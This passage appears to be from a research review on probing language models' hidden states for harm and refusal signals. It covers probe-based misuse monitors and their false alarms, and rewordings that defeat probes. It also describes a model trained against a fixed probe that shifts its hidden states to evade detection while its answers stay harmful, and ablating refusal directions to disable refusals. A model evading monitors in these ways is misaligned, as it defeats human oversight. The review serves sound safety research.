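Most of the false alarms disappeared when the phrasing was removed. Individual words also mattered. The probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarmingly worded prompts.

These results are strong evidence about the probes that Wang and colleagues trained, but weaker evidence about hidden states. The training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so a probe would not learn from it to distinguish requests about bombs from similarly phrased requests about bread. Some rewrites may also have been odd enough to confuse even a better probe. The researchers told GPT-4o to prefer similar-sounding words, and their example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

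The failure also occurs in earlier layers and with other kinds of classifier. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models detected between 23% and 46% of AdvBench prompts after training on BeaverTailsEval. In Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also reached 99% on familiar data and fell to between 23% and 30% on the rewrites.

Wang and colleagues then asked three of the models whether each prompt was safe. The models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each dataset correctly, and the researchers concluded that models understand harmfulness but the probes don't detect this understanding. That seems broadly right, but they report this test only for Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models might not have done as well on the bread prompts or XSTest, where a prompt's wording doesn't match its harmfulness.

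### Broader training data

Wang and colleagues can be criticized for mostly reading a single token, the last one in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' probe on an inserted assistant header rarely flagged XSTest's harmless prompts. But it also had far more training data and could use the answer as well as the request, so its better result may have little to do with the position of the token.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) keep their comparison to a single token. They collected 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, harmful requests, ordinary chat and prompt injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions). They tested a logistic probe on each benchmark after training it on the other 12. AUC on AdvBench was about 0.98 in all three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. On HarmBench it ranged from 0.81 to 0.89.

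The contrast with the near-total failures in Wang and colleagues' study suggests that a probe's training data matters more than its position. But the better probes may still not be detecting harm itself. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, so a probe trained on one could recognise the other by their shared wording.

Kramár and colleagues made this shortcut harder to use when they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data included harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks, such as requests to explain a past breach or check code for weaknesses. On new prompts, the probe they selected caught 91.4% of short attack requests and flagged 6.7% of the look-alikes. When prompted to classify the text, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the same share of attacks but flagged 14.1% of the look-alikes.

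The probe could not easily get these results from vocabulary alone, because both groups of prompts mention exploits and vulnerabilities. Phrasing could still help it, since someone seeking an explanation tends to write differently from someone planning an attack. The main results don't include a classifier based on word counts, so it is hard to say how much of the probe's success depends on phrasing.

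### Adding a question before the reading

In their main experiment, David and Fomin appended a short suffix after the user's turn, took the probe's reading at the suffix's last token, and then discarded the suffix so that it couldn't affect the answer. One suffix told the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another used the classes "A" and "B" instead, without defining them. For comparison, they also tried a suffix that told the model to read the message carefully and one that stated an irrelevant fact about the ocean.

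The table shows the average change in AUC from adding each suffix, in percentage points, over the nine benchmarks that contain malicious prompts:

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

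Classification into meaningless labels helped about as much as classification by malice. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify improves the ranking, whatever the classes are called. (Qwen had little room to improve, since its average AUC was already about 0.94.)

Naming malice did help at a stricter cut-off, set so that the probe flagged only 1% of harmless prompts. In Llama, the share of malicious prompts caught rose by 19.6 percentage points with the malicious/benign suffix and fell by 8.4 with the A/B suffix. In Gemma, it rose by 24.2 points with the malicious/benign suffix and 17.6 with the A/B suffix, but the instruction to read carefully raised it by 17.3, almost as much as the A/B suffix.

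The conclusion about classification is also weaker for probes that combine many tokens. At Llama's layer 31, four such probes averaged an AUC of 92.8% with no suffix, 94.3% with the fact about the ocean, 94.8% with A/B labels and 94.6% with malicious/benign labels. The instruction to read carefully did as well as the A/B labels. Most of the gain came from adding any text at all.

Wang and colleagues' objection concerns the words in the prompts, which the probe could still use with the A/B suffix. David and Fomin suggest that the A/B result partly answers this objection, because that suffix contains no attack vocabulary. But a suffix is the same for every prompt, so its vocabulary could not have helped the probe identify the malicious ones. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects actual harmfulness.

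Their measurements on Gemma show how much added text can change a reading. They computed a separate malicious-minus-benign direction for each source of malicious prompts. Without a suffix, the directions had little in common, with an average cosine of 0.18, but a classification suffix raised the average to 0.90. They also tested whether a direction computed from all but one source could rank prompts from the remaining source. On Gemma, the AUC was 0.74 without a suffix and about 0.93 with any suffix. Llama and Qwen reached 0.93 and 0.96 without one.

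The suffix comes after the prompt, so it didn't change Gemma's hidden states for the prompt. The clearer separation must have arisen while the model processed the suffix. This seems to mean that an inserted header or question may create part of the separation that the probe detects. The added text can't supply information about the request, but the model may combine scattered information into one harm signal that a probe can read only when that text prompts it to.

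If so, a probe's success at an inserted token shows what the model can compute when prompted, which may be more than it represented while writing its answer. This limit would apply to Zhang and colleagues' header probe, whose readings were better than those at ordinary tokens of the same answers. It would also apply to Wang and colleagues' direct questions, since a model that classifies a prompt correctly when asked may not have done so beforehand. The results for Llama and Qwen suggest the size of the effect depends on the model.

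David and Fomin leave open why classification helps. It might make any property of the input easier to read, or it might "merely recruit the model's strong safety prior". They propose testing the same suffix on a property unrelated to safety, such as the type of task. An equal improvement would favour the first explanation.

### From good rankings to useful alarms

A probe can rank prompts well and still make a poor monitor. Without a suffix, David and Fomin's probe for Gemma had an AUC of 0.96 on WildJailbreak, but it caught only 7.8% of the harmful prompts when the cut-off allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. The AUC can be high despite this because it averages over all cut-offs, including those that would flag too many ordinary users in deployment.

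For a typical figure on unfamiliar data, David and Fomin cite McKenzie and colleagues (2025), whose probe caught 43% of its targets at a false-alarm rate of 1%. (The best language-model monitor in that study caught about 55%.) Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful and a service receives 100,000 requests:

| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 43 | 57 |
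| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |

The probability that a flagged request is harmful is

P(harmful | flagged) = (0.001 × 0.43) / (0.001 × 0.43 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.041

About 4% of the flags are correct, with 23 false alarms for every harmful request caught, and more than half of the harmful requests are missed. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.043%, or one harmless request in 2,300, for half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate. Blocking every flagged request would inconvenience many people for little gain, but the flags could be used to choose which requests to examine more closely.

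Kramár and colleagues recommend using probes this way. Their cascade accepts the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. They also state that one of their probes outperforms all the language models on its own, but their main table lists a higher error for that probe (2.50%) than for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%).

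Long prompts turned out to be a serious problem for simpler probes. If a probe averages its score over all tokens, a short harmful passage can vanish in the average. In an invented example, 10 harmful tokens score +5 each and 990 ordinary tokens score −1 each. The mean is

(10 × 5 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.94

which looks harmless. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest, which here is +5.

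Taking a maximum has its own risk, because a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. One design that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe did much better:

| Test | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
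| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attack requests in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks in newly written disguises | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack request in long prompts, though it caught 86% of those in short prompts. A probe may therefore fail because of how it combines tokens rather than because of what the hidden states contain. The selected probe handled long prompts without having trained on any, but it missed over 40% of the newly disguised attacks.

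The work informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Anthropic also uses hidden states to monitor its models in production, partly with tools that translate them into text. Lindsey (2026) explains in the December *Interpretability team priorities update* that such monitoring has become more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. One of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. But Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is mainly concerned with misbehaviour by the model itself, so its judgement applies only indirectly to probes for harmful requests.

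An adversary can hide such signals from a monitor. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

### Training a model against its own probe

A developer can make a probe unreliable without any adversary, by using its score to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* examines when this happens. The researchers used a Llama 3 8B model whose refusals they had removed and a Mistral 7B model that had never learned to refuse. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe gave every answer token a score z, and training reduced

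loss = max(0, 1 + z)

averaged over the tokens. The loss is zero once z is −1 or lower, well on the harmless side of the probe's cut-off. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions.

The model can lower this loss by writing less harmful answers or by shifting its hidden states while the answers stay harmful. With a fixed probe, the model shifted its hidden states, and the loss fell to zero while the harmfulness of its answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

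When the researchers kept updating the probe after each training step, the models' responses became much less harmful, but the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They tended instead to produce broken text, offer empty content or reinterpret the request, as when Llama answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Training against a harm signal can therefore make a model safer without teaching it to refuse.

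New probes on these models had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training. The main figures come from held-out examples from the same data as the probes' training examples. Wang and colleagues' probes also did well on familiar data like this, so the figures don't show that a new probe would catch harm in unfamiliar prompts.

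## Does the model itself use the signal that a probe reads?

Even a probe that detects harm itself, and not just the wording typical of harmful requests, may be reading information that has no effect on the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists this as a standard problem with probes, since later layers may never use what the probe decodes. To test this, researchers have to change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes.

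### Decodable and used

Suppose a model's hidden states have two entries. Its later layers produce a refusal whenever the first entry exceeds 2, and they do not use the second.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | (4, 3) | refusal |
| Harmful, disguised | (1, 3) | answer |
| Harmless | (0, 0) | answer |

A probe on the second entry separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, although that entry plays no part in the output. Interventions expose this:

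- **Ablation.** Removing the second entry from the plain harmful prompt gives (4, 0), and the model still refuses. Removing the first gives (0, 3), and the model answers while the probe still reports harm.
- **Steering.** Adding 3 to the harmless prompt's second entry changes nothing. Adding 3 to its first entry causes a refusal.
- **Patching.** Replacing the disguised prompt's state with the plain prompt's state brings the refusal back, but both entries came along, so this doesn't show which of them mattered.

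A direction can also mix the two entries. The difference between the plain harmful and harmless prompts is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) at length one. Ablating that direction turns (4, 3) into (0, 0) and the model answers, so the direction passes a causal test. The disguised prompt, (1, 3), projects onto it at 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, just above a cut-off of 2.5 halfway between the two groups. But 1.8 of the 2.6 comes from the second entry, which the model doesn't use. A direction can therefore cause refusals on prompts the model refuses, even if most of its signal in a complying run comes from an entry the model doesn't use.

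Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for such a mixture in a truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements incorrectly, and split the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how much a small change in each feature shifted the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

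Ablating features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many features the researchers removed. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Part of the gap between the shared and probe-only features is expected, because the researchers selected the shared features for their influence on the output. The gap was also smaller on held-out statements, where ablating the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and ablating the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

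Two equally accurate probes can also differ in causal effect. Kazei retrained a refusal probe on hidden states from before a normalisation step. The new probe classified answers as well as the original, but pushing the model along its direction had only half the effect.

A failed steering test doesn't prove that the information is unused, either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction representing a feature in the hidden state can be almost at right angles to the direction a probe uses to read it, though not if both vectors have lengths close to 1. If the two directions are almost at right angles, adding the probe's direction could miss the feature.

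A wrong output also doesn't show that the information was lost before the last layer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on that layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials in which the model gave a wrong one. Information can even reach the model's output scores without changing its choice. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes how a model might always choose the first option even though its score for the second option determines the correct answer exactly. Similarly, a refusal word could score higher than usual in a complying model but still score lower than another word.

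Causal evidence that models use a harm signal comes from prompts they refuse. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes removing a harm direction during 200 disguised requests that the model would normally refuse. The refusal rate fell substantially from above 90%, so the model was using something along that direction. This doesn't establish that the model uses whatever remains along that direction when it complies.

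### A refusal feature that spoils the answer

A refusal signal can affect an answer that contains no refusal. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, with and without statements suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model got every question right without the statements and 48.1% right with them. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model wasn't systematically avoiding the right answer.

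The model still represented which answer was correct. A feature that normally marks correct answers was more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the model selected the right option and then reversed its choice in a late layer, because the attention heads that normally fetch the correct answer often attended to the wrong one.

An attention head gives each earlier token a score, the product of a *query* computed at the current token and a *key* computed at the earlier one. It takes most of its information from the tokens with the highest scores. Queries and keys both depend on features in the hidden states, so researchers can calculate how much each pair of features adds to a score. Three pairs matter here:

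| Query feature | Key feature | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple-choice answer is needed | Correct answer | Raises it strongly |
| "Refuse and redirect" | Harm detected | Lowers it strongly |
| "Refuse and redirect" | Correct answer | Negligible |

The researchers named the "refuse and redirect" feature after the texts that activate it, in which an assistant notices harm and offers an alternative. Its interaction with harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

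As an invented example, suppose the head normally gives the correct option a score of 3 and the wrong option a score of 0. If the harm interaction lowers these scores by 3.5 and 0.4, they become −0.5 and −0.4, and the head attends slightly more to the wrong option. This can happen even if the refusal feature doesn't identify the correct answer, as long as harm detection is stronger on that option, perhaps because the correct answer would help the user do harm.

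Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. Weakening harm detection on the correct option didn't consistently help, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. These results are preliminary, and the researchers compare them to experiments shared at a lab meeting. Still, the evidence that this feature causes the errors is strong, because general disruption is unlikely to raise a model's accuracy from near chance to 93%.

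In this experiment, a refusal signal is active and affects the output even though the model never declines. But the output is degraded, so the study doesn't show that such a signal is active when a model gives a competent harmful answer. It does show that counting refusal phrases can overstate compliance, because a wrong answer without a refusal phrase counts as compliance. Epifantsev and colleagues found almost no refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous multiple-choice questions. They used a different model and different questions, so we can't generalize from either result to all multiple-choice formats.

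The feature may also represent something broader than refusing harmful requests. The researchers found a similar interaction when users list medical symptoms, in which case the model typically declines to diagnose and recommends seeing a doctor.

### Adding back a missing difference

A more direct test is to find what a compliant model's hidden state lacks compared with its state when it refuses, and put that back. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) did this with three versions of the same harmful request. The direct version endorsed a harmful claim, the rephrased version raised the claim without endorsing it, and the reaffirmed version added the endorsement again. Across 108 such sets, Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 29.6% of the direct requests, 8.3% of the rephrased ones and 19.4% of the reaffirmed ones. Reaffirming the claim restored the request's meaning, but it recovered only about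 half of the refusals lost through rephrasing.

The researchers selected 13 sets in which the model refused the direct version and neither of the others. At layer 52 of 64, they took the hidden states of the last 21 prompt tokens and computed

m = h(direct) − h(reaffirmed)

They then added m, or part of it, while the model processed the reaffirmed request:

| Added to the reaffirmed request | Refusals restored |
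|---|---|
| All of m | 12 of 13 |
| The part of m along the change caused by rephrasing | 11 of 13 |
| That part, without its component along a refusal direction | 1 of 13 |
| The rest of m | 0 of 13 |
| Random directions | 0 of 13 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it appears. Adding all of m to h(reaffirmed) gives exactly h(direct), which amounts to patching from a run in which the model refuses. The patch may simply copy that refusal, as patching can after fine-tuning.

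The other rows show which part of the imported state produces the effect. Removing the component along the refusal direction, which was derived from separate prompts, eliminated nearly all of the effect. The model's starting point also mattered. The part of m that restored 11 refusals in reaffirmed requests restored none in the rephrased ones, whose refusal readings were already lower. When the researchers made up the shortfall along the refusal direction, 11 of the 13 refusals returned, compared with one for a random push of the same size.

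These results are consistent with a refusal signal that has become too weak to cause a refusal. Rephrasing lowered the reading along the refusal direction in 99 of 105 additional samples, and reaffirming recovered 63% of the loss.

The way the cases were selected limits how far the 12 of 13 result generalises. The model refused the direct request in all 13, so there was always a refusing state to copy. In about 70% of the 108 sets, it answered even the direct request, so this method had no refusing state to copy. The selection also excludes every set in which reaffirming was enough to restore the refusal. Requests whose outcome depends on small differences in wording are probably near the model's refusal threshold, where a modest intervention can be enough to restore refusal.

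Xu and colleagues partly addressed the problem of copying by averaging m over the 13 cases and adding this fixed vector to new requests. The vector restored refusal in 11 of 15 new cases, while random vectors restored it in at most 2. Adding the vector also made the model refuse 2 of 26 harmless requests that it had been answering. But the researchers selected the 15 new cases for the same mismatch, so we can't tell from them how often the correction would work on harmful requests in general.

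The study also found that being able to decode information at an early layer did not mean that an intervention there would work. A simple classifier could tell the three versions apart almost perfectly at every layer, including the first. Yet patching the last two prompt tokens had almost no effect on the first word of the answer at any layer up to 24, and its effect levelled off only around layer 51. The information may have reached the later layers through other tokens.

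### Separate weights for harmful answers

If a model can recognise harm without acting on it, different weights may support the two abilities. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by deleting weights from Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. For each weight W, they computed

score = W × ∂loss/∂W

where the loss is low if the model finds a given harmful response probable. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −score, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps the model produce the response. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, but spared any that were also important for ordinary instructions.

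This removed at most 0.001% of the weights, or about 80,000 of Llama's 8 billion. In the hardest of the main tests, which also disabled refusal and supplied the start of an answer, the average harmfulness of Llama's answers fell from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

The researchers also identified weights using examples of a single type of harm, such as malware, after removing any that overlapped with the type they would test. Deleting those weights substantially reduced harmful answers of other types, including hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to share part of a mechanism. These weights are necessary for much of the harmful output but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only them stops working.

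To see what happened to recognition, the researchers asked the models whether requests were harmful and why:

| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

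For the first three rows, the researchers supplied the start of each answer, because after the deletion the models often refused even to discuss harm without it. The models kept most of their ability to recognise harm, but Llama now called almost a third of the harmless requests harmful. The ability to produce harmful answers can therefore be only partly separated from the ability to judge harm.

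The researchers also tried to remove only the models' ability to recognize harm. When they deleted the weights that supported recognition in Qwen, it called every request harmless but could still explain harm well. Qwen may have lost the ability to answer "yes" when asked whether a request is harmful, rather than the underlying judgement. In Llama, the researchers couldn't remove recognition without also damaging factual recall and coherence. All of these tests measure what models write about harm, so they don't show whether the signal that a probe reads depends on separate weights.

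Refusal was easier to locate in the model than the production of harmful answers. Deleting refusal-related weights in only five consecutive layers of Llama, 11 to 15, disabled refusal as effectively as deleting them throughout the model. No comparable group of layers was enough to disable harmful answers.

Deleting the harmful-answer weights also brought refusals back when the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the deleted weights normally inhibit refusal. We would expect this result if the model had a suppressed disposition to refuse, because the deletion adds no refusal signal from outside. But the pruned Llama also refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3% before pruning. A general shift towards refusing would explain both results.

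### One vector, four behaviours

Many of the causal tests add a direction to the hidden state and treat the resulting behaviour as evidence of what the direction means. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges this. Hewitt trained a single steering vector v and four strengths so that each strength produced a different behaviour:

h' = h + αv, with a different task for each of four values of α

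Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced a different behaviour on their own but produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together. So increasing a vector's strength doesn't necessarily produce more of the same concept, and adding two vectors doesn't necessarily combine their concepts. A vector that makes a model refuse at one strength could do something else at another, so the refusal alone wouldn't show that the vector represents refusal.

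Hewitt searched for these vectors by optimisation, whereas refusal directions usually come from averages of the model's own hidden states, so one could object that the results may not apply to refusal directions. Hewitt answers that averages in such a high-dimensional space are odd objects too, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely. The demand is reasonable, but the experiments are counterexamples to a general rule. They don't show that any particular refusal direction behaves this way, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

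Evidence from other steering vectors gives the objection some support. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether vectors that steer Gemma-2-2B towards a concept contain the sparse autoencoder feature for it. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This might be partly because sparse autoencoders don't always capture a concept well.

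Arditi and colleagues' steering tests show that their direction causes refusals at the strength they used, but the tests don't show what the direction represents in ordinary use. A direction can cause refusals in steering tests even if the model barely relies on it otherwise. Joad and colleagues found one that could make Gemma refuse, although Gemma's normal refusals hardly depended on it.

Ablation is less vulnerable than steering because it removes only as much of a component as the model produced. If refusals disappear and other abilities remain, the model depended on that component to refuse, whatever the component represents. The same reasoning applies to results that involve no steering direction, such as the attention-head patching by Chowdhury and colleagues, Kwon's blocking of attention to a prefill in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, and the weight deletions by Orgad and colleagues.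 In all three, a comparable control intervention did not have the same effect.

Removing refusal suppression heads in reasoning models adds no direction either, but that experiment had no random control. Patching whole hidden states avoids the objection too, but it can't separate refusal from everything else in the patched-in state.

Hewitt's challenge still applies to the interpretation of the feature in the Claude experiment as "refuse and redirect". The causal claim is better supported, because Goel and colleagues also traced how the feature interferes with attention. When they suppressed the feature, attention shifted back towards the correct answer, as their explanation predicts.

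The objection is most serious for intermediate readings in complying models. In *Question, Then Affirm*, recovering 63% of the lost reading along the refusal direction need not mean recovering 63% of the tendency to refuse. The tests on the 13 selected cases suggest that a higher reading makes refusal more likely within that range. Nobody has tested the direction at the observed strength for most of the partial signals that probes find in complying models.

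## Does the signal come from safety training or from general knowledge of harm?

A model trained on crime reports, toxicology textbooks and warnings about scams can tell harmful text from harmless text even if it has no tendency to refuse. A probe that detects harm while the model complies may therefore be detecting only general knowledge of harm. The word "prior" implies more than this knowledge. It implies a tendency to refuse that came from safety training and that something suppresses when the model complies. The most direct way to test for such a tendency is to compare models before and after safety training.

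Two findings favour the view that the signal comes from safety training. Signs of harm are concentrated at the assistant header, where models are trained to refuse. When Zhang and colleagues re-inserted the header partway through harmful answers, better-aligned models went back to refusing more readily than less aligned ones.

The same experiments also provide evidence against safety training as the source. Harm was about as easy to detect in the hidden states of models that recovered refusals poorly, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as in those of models that recovered them well. We would expect this if the signal came from general knowledge, because models with little safety training were still trained on much the same text. Chat training also places the header before every answer, including helpful ones, so a model could learn to collect all kinds of information about a request there.

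### Harm signals before safety training

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) argues that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining. The researchers trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the hidden state at the last prompt token. Accuracy was close to chance before the first layer, as expected, because the vector there represents only the last token. It was close to 100% a few layers later, but this is weak evidence of ethical concepts, since word counts alone can separate many collections of harmful and harmless prompts.

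*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In all 35 combinations of base model and moral category, the hidden states separated the relevant moral language significantly. The researchers conclude that post-training reorganizes this structure but doesn't introduce it. However, the weakest combinations only had to exceed an AUC of 0.55, which is a low threshold.

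Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in base models. They ran the models on harmful and harmless prompts and measured the cosine between the hidden states and the refusal direction from the matching chat model. The cosine was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They suggest that safety training "hooks into" a direction that already exists. In a base model, that direction may represent only harm, so a high cosine there would be weak evidence of refusal.

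A study of individual neurons gives some idea of what safety training changes. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, examined eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruct version. For every MLP neuron, they computed

δ = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on benign prompts

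They kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences in either direction, then set those neurons to zero while the model answered 100 harmful requests. These are the refusal rates for four of the eight pairs:

| Model | Instruct, before → after | Base, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.4% → 20.2% | 2.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.7% → 12.1% | 12.1% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% → 13.1% | 20.2% → 16.2% |
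| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% → 5.1% | 35.4% → 21.2% |

In the instruct models, these neurons clearly contribute to refusal. Herring and colleagues also found neurons in the base models whose activity differed similarly between harmful and benign prompts, but changing that activity mostly altered what the text was about, and doubling it never produced a refusal. They conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing distinction into a "refusal gate".

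The base-model results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Several base models refused so rarely that removing the neurons could hardly lower the rate, and in Qwen2.5-72B, which refused fairly often, refusals fell by two fifths. The paper also reports two sets of baseline refusal rates for the unmodified instruct models. Llama-3.2-1B refuses 43.4% of harmful requests in one and 90% in the other. The researchers attribute the gap to using fewer prompts to choose the neurons, but how the neurons are chosen can't affect an unmodified model.

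They also report that the selected neurons are in the last tenth of the layers in both versions. This holds for every task they sampled, so it may only mean that activations differ more in late layers, whatever the subject. Because they selected neurons separately in each version, the experiment doesn't show that particular neurons changed function.

### Some base models refuse

Safety training may not be the only source of refusals. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

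The researchers then tested whether base and chat models refuse in the same way. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the refusal direction removed nearly all of the base models' refusals. Adding the direction, whether computed from the base or the chat model, made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests. It could also make them refuse harmless ones. The researchers infer that chat fine-tuning strengthens a mechanism that pretraining already produced.

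Their finding seems to contradict that of Herring and colleagues, who couldn't make base models refuse by doubling a few neurons' activity. But that intervention may push much less strongly towards refusal than adding a vector to the residual stream does.

LLaMA 1 behaved differently. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but ablating the direction didn't stop the refusals. Ablation did stop refusals in Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, when the direction was computed from Vicuna but not when it was computed from LLaMA 1. Steering LLaMA 1 with its own direction often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help.

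One possible reason for the difference is contaminated pretraining data. Developers trained Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 after ChatGPT's release, so the data may include ChatGPT's refusals. A commenter pointed out that the data for the later Qwen2 includes synthetic text and instruction-following examples, and that Gemma 2's developers filtered out unsafe text. A model trained on such data isn't a reliable example of one without safety training.

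Contamination is unlikely to explain every case, because LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT. A reply below the post reports refusals from Pythia 12B, whose training data, the Pile, also predates ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only "User" and "Assistant" labels. When the prompt opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused 100%, often by claiming incompetence. The reply gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so Pythia may have been refusing everything.

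Refusals may also come from pretraining. A base model continues text, and assistants in written text often decline improper requests. One commenter observed that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a henchman. On this account, the model learns during pretraining both what is harmful and which characters refuse, and the prompt determines which character it imitates. Safety training could then make it usually imitate the assistant that refuses.

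### How much does post-training change?

If chat training only strengthened an existing mechanism, a direction from the base model should also control refusal in the chat model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested this and found that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers only to a limited extent. A noisy estimate could make two directions look different, but *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that repeated estimates from the same model mostly had cosines above 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. (In Qwen3-8B's post-trained versions, they fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some earlier layers.)

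The two transfer results can both be right if post-training adds a component to an existing one. In an invented example, the base model refuses when the first entry of its hidden state exceeds 2, and the chat model refuses when its two entries add up to more than 2. Harmless prompts give (0, 0) in both models, while a harmful prompt gives (3, 0) in the base model and (3, 3) in the chat model. The difference between the harmful and harmless states, scaled to length 1, is the base direction (1, 0) in the base model and the chat direction (0.71, 0.71) in the chat model.

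| Intervention on the harmful prompt | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0), refusal | (3, 3), refusal |
| Ablate the base direction | (0, 0), answer | (0, 3), refusal |
| Ablate the chat direction | (1.5, −1.5), answer | (0, 0), answer |

The chat direction stops refusals in both the chat and base models, although half of the chat model's signal is new. Its effect on the base model therefore doesn't show that safety training only amplified a signal that was already there.

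Pretraining can also give a model a tendency to avoid harmful answers, even without separate safety training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) trained a model on pretraining data prepared with safety in mind. Before any instruction or safety tuning, the model's attack success rate was 11%, compared with 44% for a standard base model. In such a model, general knowledge of harm is harder to distinguish from a safety prior.

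### Transplanting aligned weights

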